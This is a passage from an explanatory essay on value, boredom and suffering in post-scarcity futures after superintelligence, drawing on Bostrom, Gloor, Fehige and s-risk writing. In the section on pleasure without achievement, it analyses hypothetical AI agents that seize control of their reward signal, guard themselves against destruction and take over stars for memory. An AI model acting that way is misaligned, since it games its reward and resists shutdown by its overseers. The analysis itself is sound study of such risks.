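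Post-scarcity can last only if something limits the population, because land and energy become scarce again if it keeps growing. In *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Smith quotes an earlier essay in which Bostrom warned that even rapid space colonisation could not keep up with uploaded minds that copied themselves freely. If 10 trillion of these minds doubled in number every century, there would be about 10³⁸ after 8,300 years, which is Sandberg's minimum estimate of how many people could live across all the galaxies within reach. By then, colonists travelling at almost the speed of light would have crossed less than a tenth of the Milky Way.

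### The stages of *Deep Utopia*

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what humans would live for if superintelligence went well. According to Smith, the book describes five kinds of utopia, each more radical than the last. The first has better laws and culture but still has scarcity. The table gives an example of what would become pointless in each of the other four.

| Stage | What has changed | What loses its point |
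|---|---|---|
| Post-scarcity | Resources are abundant, though people still work to put them to use | Storing food in case the harvest fails |
| Post-work | Nobody has to work for a living | Taking a dull job to pay the rent |
| Post-instrumental | No practical purpose requires human effort | Going to the gym, because nanobots can keep you fit while you sleep |
| Plastic | People can reshape their bodies and minds at will | Practising a language, because a machine can add it to your brain |

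People who lose only their jobs can still keep fit, study and bring up children. Bostrom calls this "shallow redundancy" (Hammerton 2024, reviewing *Deep Utopia*). "Deep redundancy" begins when machines do those things better too. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* quotes Bostrom's suggestion that parents might then slightly harm their children by indulging in "DIY parenting".

The plastic stage needs the most difficult technology. To install a language in a person's brain, a machine would have to read billions or trillions of synapses and interpret what they encode. It would have to work out how to add the language without damaging other knowledge or changing the person's character too much, and then alter the synapses. Bostrom told Bi that this would require a mature superintelligence.

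People in a post-work world could still want more than they have, with no useful way to get it. The owner of the second-biggest yacht would want a bigger one, but he could not earn it by working if machines did every job better and more cheaply.

In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis objects that Bostrom considers only humans, although a plastic world would mostly contain other kinds of minds. Many of those minds would lose nothing by becoming redundant. A mind that wants theorems proved and doesn't care who proves them should welcome a machine that does it better. Redundancy is a loss only to agents who want to achieve something by their own effort, or who want others to need them.

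### Five sources of value

Bostrom proposes several things that could still make a redundant life worth living, starting with pleasure. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, you walk through the woods at sunrise and feel the joy you felt at the birth of your first child, combined with the excitement Einstein felt when he first glimpsed relativity. One objection is that these feelings would be a kind of cheating, because nothing has happened to justify them. Bostrom thinks that people who object might change their minds if they tried such pleasure. But trying it could change what they want without showing that they had been wrong, just as Gandhi would approve of killing after taking a pill that made him want to kill.

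Pleasure might be worth more if it came with what Bostrom calls "experience texture", such as an appreciation of beauty or an understanding of some truth. For example, people with taste enhanced to that of a great critic could spend eternity reading great books. They might eventually run out of art that was interesting enough. Bostrom suggests that they could then adjust their standards to notice finer differences, but they would be changing their standards to fit the art available.

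Some activities seem worth doing for their own sake, such as Smith's examples of building sandcastles and watching birds. But according to Davis's review, Bostrom finds that many activities we value this way owe much of their appeal to being useful. Someone who loves cooking for her family may enjoy it less once a machine can always make them a better dinner. Bird-watching is less likely to lose its appeal, since most people who do it never expected it to be useful.

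People could also adopt artificial purposes that restrict the means they may use. Golfers can't carry the ball to the hole, and climbers refuse to take a helicopter up Everest. The Astral Codex Ten review questions whether sport would survive complete knowledge. If a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you would ever lift, a weightlifting contest would have little suspense. Chess players have kept competing since computers overtook them, but they still don't know in advance which of them will win.

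Climbers may also want real danger. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where no machine would rescue them. The reviewer asks what should happen if a climber falls into a crevasse and begs to be saved after all.

Social and cultural ties can create purposes that are less arbitrary. If A wants B to be satisfied, and B wants A to do something personally, no machine can do it for A. For example, a couple may be disappointed if a speaker at their wedding had a machine write the speech. The reviewer finds some versions gimmicky, such as B promising to be sad unless A climbs Everest, just to give A a reason to climb. Such ties could weaken if people came to prefer artificial companions. Bostrom admits that a generation that grew up with them might regard the preference for human company as a hang-up.

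Hammerton mainly criticises Bostrom for never saying how to weigh these values against one another, so we can't tell whether great pleasure would make up for a lack of purpose. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which redundant people could not do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough.

### Whether long lives become boring

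Even a good life might become boring if it lasted long enough. The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed this in *The Makropulos Case*, named after a play about a woman who has been 42 for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened, and she chooses to die.

Williams's argument is about categorical desires, which give you a reason to go on living. Wanting to finish a novel can be one, whereas wanting to avoid toothache matters only if you are going to be alive anyway. He argued that you will eventually exhaust the desires that suit your character if it stays the same. If it changes completely, it is unclear why you should now look forward to that later person's life.

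*Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) distinguishes several kinds of immortality and boredom, and argues that immortality need not be boring. Other philosophers think that whether it is boring depends on the individual's psychology, or that exhausted desires can revive. Some pleasures also seem repeatable. Bostrom suggests that your 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you drank a century earlier.

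Peer, an uploaded human in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, runs software that gives him a new passion at random intervals. One of these passions is carving table legs, which he does over and over and finds completely satisfying. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky calls the passage "utterly horrifying", because the last leg taught Peer nothing new. Yudkowsky wants boredom to be relieved by learning something new rather than by switching it off.

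A long-lived civilisation might run out of new things to learn. Yudkowsky points out that learning is fun but leaves less fun to be had later. Solving a first Rubik's Cube teaches you about sequences of moves and about positions that are impossible to solve, but a larger cube then teaches you much less. Cleverer minds learn such lessons faster, but they can also understand problems that were previously beyond them, as a Rubik's Cube is beyond a chimpanzee.

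Yudkowsky also appeals to the Busy Beaver problem, which asks for the most steps a simple computer with N internal states can run and still eventually stop. For N from 1 to 4 the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. For N = 5 it is 47,176,870, which mathematicians proved in 2024. No single program can find the answer for every N, which suggests to him that there is an endless series of insights that don't follow from earlier ones, though he does not think this is conclusive. One reader replied that solving yet another irrelevant mathematical problem is no better than carving another table leg.

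Another reader pointed out that if minds could copy insights from one another, only discoveries new to the whole civilisation might still be fun. If 10 trillion people each wanted one such discovery a day, they would need 3.65 quadrillion a year. If they agreed not to tell one another the answers, they could all make the same 365. Bostrom suggests that ignorance could become a scarce good, which people would save for special occasions like a rare champagne.

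Many agents would never tire of their final goals. A machine needs to try new methods when the old ones fail, but it can keep the same final goal indefinitely. Happiness-maximisers that had found the best possible hedonium could make more of it for a trillion years without wanting a change.

### Pleasure without achievement

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine. While you floated in a tank, it would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do these things, not just experience doing them. Critics reply that we may simply be attached to the life we know. If you learned that the machine had produced your present life, you might not want to leave it either.

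An agent is more likely to plug in if its goal is about its own experiences or inputs. A machine that wants the largest possible reward signal will seize control of that signal if it can, and it would have a similar reason to use Ring and Orseau's delusion box. The theorem-provers would refuse, because imaginary proofs don't count towards their goal. Happiness-maximisers who care about everyone's happiness would also refuse if their own bliss would stop them from making more hedonium elsewhere.

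An agent that has seized control of its reward signal may still want security, since the reward stops if someone destroys the agent or cuts its power. Suppose it receives the maximum reward of 1 each year and has a probability p of being destroyed each year. Its expected total reward is about 1/p. Reducing p from one in 10,000 to one in a million raises the total from 10,000 to a million, so it would be worth giving up half the reward for ever to maintain guards. But if the agent discounts future reward at 10 per cent a year, the total is about 1/(0.1 + p), which is roughly 10 at either level of risk, so the agent has almost no reason to give up reward for protection.

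If an agent's reward is a number with no upper limit, the agent may want more memory to store a larger one. A memory of n bits can hold whole numbers up to 2ⁿ − 1, so each extra bit roughly doubles the maximum. Such an agent could use the matter and energy of every star to add memory, even if it had no other interest in the outside world.

An agent that rewrote its utility function to give every outcome the top score would then be as content to be destroyed as to survive. But if it foresaw that its scores would stop when it was destroyed, it would have a reason to set up safeguards before making the change.

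Pleasure might also stop a civilisation from advancing. In *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (MIT Technology Review, 2009), the neuroscientist Ed Boyden worries that intelligent beings would invent technologies so absorbing that they lost interest in anything else. He compares the result to a fixed point in mathematics, a value that a function leaves unchanged. For example, if each generation with ability x produces a successor with ability 10 + x/2, a first generation with ability 4 is followed by generations with abilities 12, 16 and 18. Later generations approach 20, and a generation at 20 would produce another at 20. In Good's intelligence explosion, by contrast, each generation improves on the last without levelling off.

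Boyden suggests this might explain why we have not found extraterrestrials, since they may have stayed at home to watch television. But a few groups that stayed interested in the outside world would be enough for us to detect them. His worry is more plausible for a singleton that gives everyone the same entertainment.

### Competing for what stays scarce

Abundance can make people compete harder for whatever remains scarce. Suppose everyone has an income of 100 and spends 70 on material goods and 30 on seats at a famous theatre. If material goods become a thousand times cheaper, the same goods cost 0.07. If everyone then spends the remaining 99.93 on seats, the price more than triples, but the theatre has no more seats than before.

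People could also come to want things they now hardly notice. Bostrom compares subtle values, such as honouring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, to stars that the Sun hides during the day. He expects these values to matter more once no urgent problems remain.

Post-scarcity would end many instrumental goals, such as storing grain or earning rent, but it seems more likely to change final goals than to remove them. People who wanted only comfort could have it, and would then mainly want to keep it. People who wanted to outrank others would be no closer to satisfaction unless they chose to remove that desire from their minds. Minds whose goal is to prove theorems would be little affected, because they never wanted food or houses, and the stars they do want would still be limited in number.

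## Whether unmet goals would cause suffering

A civilisation devoted to proving theorems could always use another star, so it would never have as many as it wants. It would not necessarily suffer as a result, because an agent can fall far short of its goals without feeling anything. An agent can also feel terrible when the world is exactly as it wants.

### Goals, preferences and feelings

Suppose the gardeners have planted a garden 1,000 light years from home, and an asteroid destroys it. This frustrates their preference at once, because a preference is frustrated if the agent only fails to get what it wants, whatever it feels. The gardeners will feel no worse until light from the impact reaches them 1,000 years later. If a faulty telescope shows them a dead planet while the garden is thriving, they may grieve even though they have what they wanted.

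A goal can also go unachieved without frustrating anyone's preference. Suppose the gardeners died out long ago, and one of the simple machines they sent to seed new planets is stuck in a crater. Its task is unfinished, but nobody is left who wants it done. The failure frustrates a preference only if the wishes of the dead still count, or if the machine wants something.

Even in humans, unmet wants don't reliably show how someone feels. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a study of people in the slums of Calcutta, who were less satisfied with life than richer people but more satisfied than their conditions might suggest. One mother had lost two daughters but took joy in her surviving son, who was about to start work at a bakery. Sotala and Gloor add that satisfaction with life is a judgement, which can differ from how someone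 feels.

### Utility has no natural zero

An observer might hope to settle the matter by looking at an agent's utility function and calling the agent frustrated whenever its score is low. But no score is low in itself. If u is a utility function, then

v = a × u + b, with a greater than 0,

describes the same preferences and leads to the same choices. The planet-lovers scored a galaxy 0, 1 or 3 for having no living planets, one or three, and preferred a gamble worth 1.5 to a certain planet worth 1. Subtract 3 from every number, and the gamble is worth −1.5 and the certain planet −2, so they still gamble. On the first scale, nothing that could happen is worse than zero. On the second, even three living planets only just reach zero. None of their choices could reveal which scale is right. Multiplying every number by a million changes nothing either, so it can't make them a million times as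 frustrated.

An agent can be called frustrated only relative to a baseline, and decision theory does not supply one. If the baseline is the best possible outcome, theorem-provers who value every theorem equally are always infinitely far below it, because there is no limit to how many theorems they could prove. If the baseline is what they expected, proving 900 theorems frustrates them if they forecast 1,000 but pleases them if they forecast 800.

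Whether theorem-provers preferred survival to non-existence would not show how it felt to be them. They would choose whichever led to more theorems, even if one extra proof meant a million years of agony instead of a painless death. Non-existence may still seem a more natural baseline, since people do compare their lives with it. In a survey that Sotala and Gloor cite, most hospital patients with severe illnesses rated some conditions, such as depending on a feeding tube, as worse than death.

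### Wanting as a debt

Some philosophers treat having no unmet wants as the baseline. The nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer held that a blind, insatiable will underlies the whole world and that all willing springs from a lack. In his view, satisfying a desire ends one lack, but boredom or another desire then takes its place. He recommended minimising our natural desires to gain a more tranquil frame of mind (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arthur Schopenhauer*, 2003).

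This account is plausible for hunger but doubtful for the theorem-provers, because it assumes that lacking something hurts. A shopping list can record a lack of eggs without any suffering, and an artificial planner's list of stars might be similar.

The philosopher Christoph Fehige's version does not depend on feelings. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), he argues that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference at all, a view he calls antifrustrationism. In his example, Kate takes a pill that makes her want the tree closest to Sydney Opera House to be red, and someone paints it red for her. Fehige asks whether this does her any favour. If it does not, creating a desire and satisfying it adds no value.

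*Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz 2023) contrasts this with a "proactive" view, on which new satisfied desires do benefit a person. If all desires are equally strong, the two views give the following scores.

| View | Satisfied desire | No desire | Frustrated desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Antifrustrationist | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The philosopher Peter Singer compared the view in the second row to a ledger in which each new desire is a debit and satisfying it merely cancels the debit. Derek Parfit's drug example supports the same view. In it, an injection's only effect is to make someone wake every morning with a strong desire for more of the drug, which she can satisfy immediately. Parfit thought it implausible that the injection benefits her.

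Advanced technology makes such cases a much bigger problem for the proactive view. A civilisation could build trillions of minds whose only desire is that hydrogen atoms should have one proton. These desires would all be satisfied as long as hydrogen existed, so the proactive view implies that creating these minds would be extremely good.

Other cases favour the proactive view. Introducing a friend to a dish she comes to love seems to benefit her, and someone who cares about almost nothing seems to be missing something. Dietz also mentions newborns and carefree teenagers, who may have no significant desires about their long-term future but still seem to lose a great deal if they die. That loss is hard to explain if the desires they would have formed and satisfied were worth nothing.

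Dietz tries to agree with Fehige about Kate without accepting antifrustrationism. Dietz proposes that a desire doesn't count from the standpoint of someone deciding whether to create it, but does count from everyone else's. Whoever gives Kate the pill therefore doesn't benefit her, but a bystander who can't prevent this does benefit her by painting the tree. Dietz admits the drawback that how well Kate's life goes then depends on who is asking and when.

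### Freedom from craving

In *Tranquilism* (2017), which draws on Buddhism and Epicurus, Lukas Gloor holds that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if it contains no craving for change. A craving is a conscious need for the present experience to be different. He distinguishes cravings from preferences, which are the choices someone would make if offered all the options, and which people have even while asleep. He also distinguishes them from "reflection-based" desires, such as wanting a university degree because it serves one's goals.

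If you crave a day at the beach while at work, and an enjoyable conversation then makes you forget about it, Gloor thinks the conversation has solved the problem just as well as the beach would have. Similarly, someone lying comfortably in bed at three in the morning might learn that intense pleasure is available a short, cold walk away. If he feels no craving for it, Gloor thinks it is perfectly fine for him to stay in bed.

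Critics might object that holding a newborn child is better than mere contentment. Gloor replies that much of the experience's appeal comes from its place in a person's life. If it rested on fake memories, its advantage over contentment would be more like that of pizza over potatoes, which doesn't matter to someone who is enjoying the potatoes and not thinking about pizza. This reply is less convincing for pleasures that don't depend on such context, since plenty of people would choose the pizza even if they were sure of enjoying the potatoes.

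Looking forward to a holiday is another difficult case, because it seems to be a pleasant way of wanting something. Gloor classifies it as anticipation, not craving, since the person already feels good. He also thinks the apathy of depression includes a craving to feel better, even though the person may make no effort to change anything. He bases both judgements on introspection, and accepts that other people's introspection may give different results.

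Fehige's antifrustrationism holds that an unmet preference is bad even if nobody notices. But under Gloor's tranquilism, gardeners who still believe the destroyed garden is alive may have a flawless experience, though he allows that achieving goals might matter for reasons other than experience.

### The empty world

A world of 10 billion people who each have 1,000 satisfied desires and one unmet desire scores 10 billion × (1,000 − 1), or about 10 trillion, on the proactive view. On the antifrustrationist view it scores −10 billion, which is worse than an empty world's score of zero. Even if every desire were satisfied, it would only tie with the empty world. Tranquilism also ranks an otherwise blissful world below an empty one if even one person in it has a craving. Many philosophers consider this reason enough to reject such views, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*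 lists eight works that criticise Fehige's view.

Fehige accepts the implication, as does the philosopher David Benatar. A more cautious reply is that declining to create people is very different from killing them, since killing people frustrates their wish to live. This reply works less well for long-lived civilisations. Suppose 10 billion people are alive, each with 100 wishes that depend on the world continuing. Ending the world would frustrate a trillion wishes. But if each new generation of 10 billion people has one unmet wish per person, letting the world continue would frustrate more than a trillion once more than 100 generations have passed. An antifrustrationist who counts frustrated wishes would then have to prefer ending the world, unless the wish to live carried far more weight than other wishes or killing were wrong for a separate reason.

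Gloor offers tranquilism only as an account of the value of experiences, and allows the goals of existing people, or reasons to cooperate with them, to override it. He therefore avoids recommending the end of the world, but he still holds that creating new happy beings is never intrinsically valuable.

Defenders also point out that rival views have unwelcome implications. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) responds to an objection about a near-perfect paradise and a small hell by comparing the "repugnant conclusions" of different views. Classical utilitarians, for example, may have to accept astronomical numbers of suffering minds for the sake of an even larger number of happy ones. The comparison makes the empty-world objection less decisive, because some people will find the utilitarian result harder to accept, but it doesn't make an almost perfect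 world seem worse than an empty one.

### Insatiable, satisfied and rival civilisations

These views give very different verdicts on civilisations that might exist long after a singularity.

| Civilisation | Antifrustrationism | Tranquilism |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem-provers who always want more | Worse than if they had never existed | As good as possible for them if they feel no cravings |
| Uploaded humans in the Sahara whose every wish comes true | Exactly as good as an empty world | As good as possible for them if they feel no cravings |
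| Two groups that each want sole possession of one planet | At least one group's wish is frustrated | Bad for the losers only if they crave the planet |

It is hard to say how bad the theorem-provers' unmet preferences would be. They might have a single preference, for as many theorems as possible, which they can never satisfy. Or they might have a separate preference for each of infinitely many theorems. Infinitely many would then remain unmet after a thousand proofs or a trillion, so counting them wouldn't show that more proofs make things better. An antifrustrationist could say that one world is better than another if all its unmet preferences are also unmet in the other, and the other has more. This allows comparisons between theorem-provers who prove more and those who prove less, but not between theorem-provers and gardeners.

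Greater wealth would not help the two rivals, because there is only one planet of the kind they want. Each wants sole possession, so dividing the planet would frustrate both groups, while giving it all to one would frustrate only the other. An antifrustrationist who counts only the number of frustrated wishes would therefore prefer tossing a coin for the whole planet to splitting it equally, even if the split seemed fairer.

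Each view also has implications for creating agents with large ambitions. Suppose a new mind would have n ambitions and achieve each with probability p. Its expected score is

n × (2p − 1) on the proactive view, and −n × (1 − p) on the antifrustrationist view.

A mind with 100 ambitions and a 90 per cent chance of achieving each would, on average, achieve 90 and fail at 10, scoring +80 on the proactive view and −10 on antifrustrationism. The proactive view favours creating any mind that achieves more than half its ambitions, and favours larger ambitions as long as the odds stay the same. An antifrustrationist would create the mind only if it prevented more frustration in others than it added. For example, a doctor with 10 unmet ambitions who satisfied 50 wishes that would otherwise have gone unmet would reduce the total number of unmet desires by 40. On tranquilism, the size of the ambitions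 doesn't matter in itself, because a mind can want a galaxy without craving one.

Gloor raises the harder case of someone deliberately creating a person who prefers infinite suffering to non-existence. Anyone who judged only by that person's preferences could consider the creation a success. Such a mind is plausible, since the theorem-provers would also choose agony over destruction if it led to one more proof.

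### Whether advanced minds would feel frustration

Pain changes what animals do, which is presumably why it evolved. Sotala and Gloor suggest that it might be the simplest way to change behaviour, and that a superintelligence might therefore build workers that feel pain if this made them more effective. However, evolution is weak evidence about the best design, because it can only modify existing bodies, while a mature civilisation could design its workers from scratch.

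Learning from failure does not obviously require anything unpleasant. A simple learning agent compares the reward it receives with the reward it expected:

error = reward received − reward expected.

If a reinforcement learning agent expects a reward of 10 and receives 9, the error is −1, and the agent becomes less likely to repeat what it did. If every reward were 1,000 higher, the agent would come to expect 1,010 and receive 1,009, so the error would still be −1 and it would learn the same thing. The agent learns from the difference between the expected and received rewards, and neither has to be negative.

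David Pearce proposed something similar for feelings. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he argued that minds could run on "gradients of bliss", always happy but happier in some situations than in others. A mind whose well-being fell from 90 to 70 when it touched a hot stove would have a reason to move its hand without ever feeling bad. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts about whether a system could regulate its behaviour in this sort of way without suffering. Tranquilism offers one possible reason. If the fall to 70 moves the hand by creating an urgent, conscious need for change, that need is a craving, and on Gloor's view cravings are what make suffering bad. To avoid suffering, Pearce's minds would have to move their hands for some other reason, such as a calm judgement that burns are harmful.

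Workers might also have little use for pleasure. According to the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, whom Sotala and Gloor cite, negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing when afraid, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. If Fredrickson is right, a ruler that wanted obedient workers might build minds that feel fear but no joy, since it could value quick responses without wanting the workers to build up anything of their own.

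Much of this suffering would be avoidable even if learning had to hurt. One software mind could learn a task and pass the skill to a trillion copies, which would not need to repeat its mistakes. Long-lived minds would also be surprised less often as their predictions improved. But new workers facing new tasks would still have to learn, and minds copied from human brains might inherit human reactions. People's gain in happiness from a marriage or a new job fades almost completely, but on average they never fully recover from disability or widowhood.

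Nobody yet knows which systems can feel anything. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested, few programs may be capable of it, but if very simple algorithms can suffer, a civilisation could create enormous numbers of sufferers by accident. Because of this danger, Metzinger's *Artificial Suffering* (2021) called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. It also proposed a research programme so that finer rules could replace the blanket ban as evidence came in. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that his argument rests on a category error and is unsound as he states it. A defender could answer that a precaution requires only a reasonable chance that such machines would suffer.

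Asking digital minds whether they suffer may not settle the question. In their 2025 essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that designers could build digital minds that never complain about, and even genuinely enjoy, kinds of servitude that might still be bad. Designers could also build a machine that complained constantly but felt nothing. Evidence about welfare would therefore have to come partly from a mind's internal workings.

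### Suffering as a by-product

The gardeners could cause a great deal of suffering by achieving their goal. If they filled a thousand planets with ecosystems like Earth's, their preference would be fully satisfied, but those planets would also have parasites, starvation and animals that eat one another alive.

Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on a scale vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If only one in a trillion of these lived in hellish conditions, that would be 10 trillion minds, more than a thousand times the number of people alive today. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes incidental suffering, a side effect of pursuing other goals, from agential suffering, which somebody inflicts on purpose, and natural suffering,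 which arises without any agent's intervention. The suffering of the gardeners' animals would be incidental, because the gardeners put the animals there in pursuit of their own goal.

Worker minds could suffer even if nobody intended it. Bostrom pointed out that happy workers may not be the most productive, and imagined a mind running on a steep treadmill, 49 years from its next break, which will also be its death. Hanson expects uploaded workers to be mostly happy, but Sotala and Gloor note that this depends on economic pressure happening to favour well-being. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has suggested that parts of a larger program, which he calls "suffering subroutines", might themselves suffer. Even a civilisation that protected every citizen might overlook them.

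Even a civilisation that cared about happiness might tolerate probes that feel pain if it was in a hurry. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. By that estimate, a utilitarian superintelligence that needed ten years to develop painless probes would lose about 3 × 10²² potential lives, so it might launch painful ones at once. But at the rate Ord gives for galaxies moving out of reach, a ten-year delay would lose only about one part in 500 million of the reachable galaxies. A utilitarian could still favour launching at once, but almost anyone who gave extra weight to preventing suffering would wait.

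Simulations could also cause suffering. A superintelligence might simulate people in detail to study psychology, or replay the evolution of life to estimate how common aliens are. If the simulated creatures were conscious, replaying evolution could repeat hundreds of millions of years of animal suffering. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime". Games could be as bad, since a player today may kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents, and future opponents might be able to feel it.

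Threats are different because the suffering is the point. Suppose the theorem-provers want 1,000 stars from the happiness-maximisers, and threaten to create vast numbers of tormented minds unless they get them. Carrying out the threat would cost as much as 10 stars. If the happiness-maximisers give in with probability p, the threat is worthwhile when

p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 10,

which is true for any p above about 1 per cent. The theorem-provers need not hate anyone, and would have no reason to make this threat to gardeners who didn't care about suffering. A reputation for never giving in would remove the motive, but a threatener who doubted that reputation even slightly might still try, and might then carry out the threat to protect a reputation of its own.

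Carl Shulman argues that if intense pleasure and intense suffering take the same energy to produce, even a weak tendency towards kindness should lead civilisations to produce more pleasure than suffering. Suppose they devote 1 per cent of their resources to bliss and 0.01 per cent to torment, mostly through threats. A classical utilitarian would see a large surplus of happiness. In Gloor's view, the bliss would do nothing to offset the torment, and the outcome would be terrible.

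### What could be done about it

A civilisation that understands minds well may need few extra resources to make workers that feel no pain. If such workers needed 1 per cent more energy, a singleton that cared even slightly about suffering could easily supply it. Competing groups might not be able to, because on a frontier like Hanson's, colonists who used the extra 1 per cent could fall behind those who didn't, so this remedy depends on coordination.

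Limits on creating minds would also be hard to enforce. In one of Sotala and Gloor's scenarios, every living human gets a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If one in a million of 8 billion people used their territory for cruelty, there would be 8,000 such territories. Rules against this would need an enforcer in every territory, and colonies beyond the reach of any message could abandon the rules without anyone else knowing. Founders could build the rules into the colonists' goals, but would have to get them right before the colonists left.

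Compromise would help by making wars and threats less likely. Sotala and Gloor recommend measures that many value systems could support, since almost nobody wants astronomical suffering. They oppose reducing the risk of suffering by raising the risk of extinction. They also propose fallback goals that superintelligent systems would adopt if their main goal failed certain safety checks. A fallback goal of reducing suffering could backfire, because rivals could extort the system by threatening to create suffering. A small error might also cause a system built to maximise everything humans value to minimise it instead. Yudkowsky has suggested never giving such a system a complete description of human values, so that reversing its goal would not lead it to pursue anything worse than death.

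Editing desires might relieve frustration more directly. If two groups want sole possession of the same planet, one could edit itself to want a different planet. If the theorem-provers can't have every star, they could come to want exactly the stars they have. But the edit would not produce any theorems, and by their present goal it would be a disaster. Dietz notes that we are supposed to change our beliefs to match the world, but change the world to match our desires, so changing our desires to match the world may seem like cheating. The philosopher Connie Rosati, whom he quotes, makes a similar objection to hypnosis and indoctrination. What someone comes to care about in this way does not suit her, because "she has been made to fit" it.

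Replacing an unmet desire with a satisfied one reduces frustration only if abandoned desires no longer count. If they still count, the original wish for every star remains unmet, and satisfying the new wish adds no value on the antifrustrationist view. If they don't, a ruler could remove any grievance by changing the desires of the people who have it.

A civilisation could instead edit its feelings and leave its goals alone. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia report that they feel pain but are not bothered by it, which suggests that a sensation can occur without the craving to end it. If the same is true of ambition, theorem-provers could go on wanting every star without minding that they will never have them all. They would not object to this change as long as it didn't reduce the number of theorems they proved. The change would not relieve any suffering among the workers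 and simulated creatures they used to pursue their goals.
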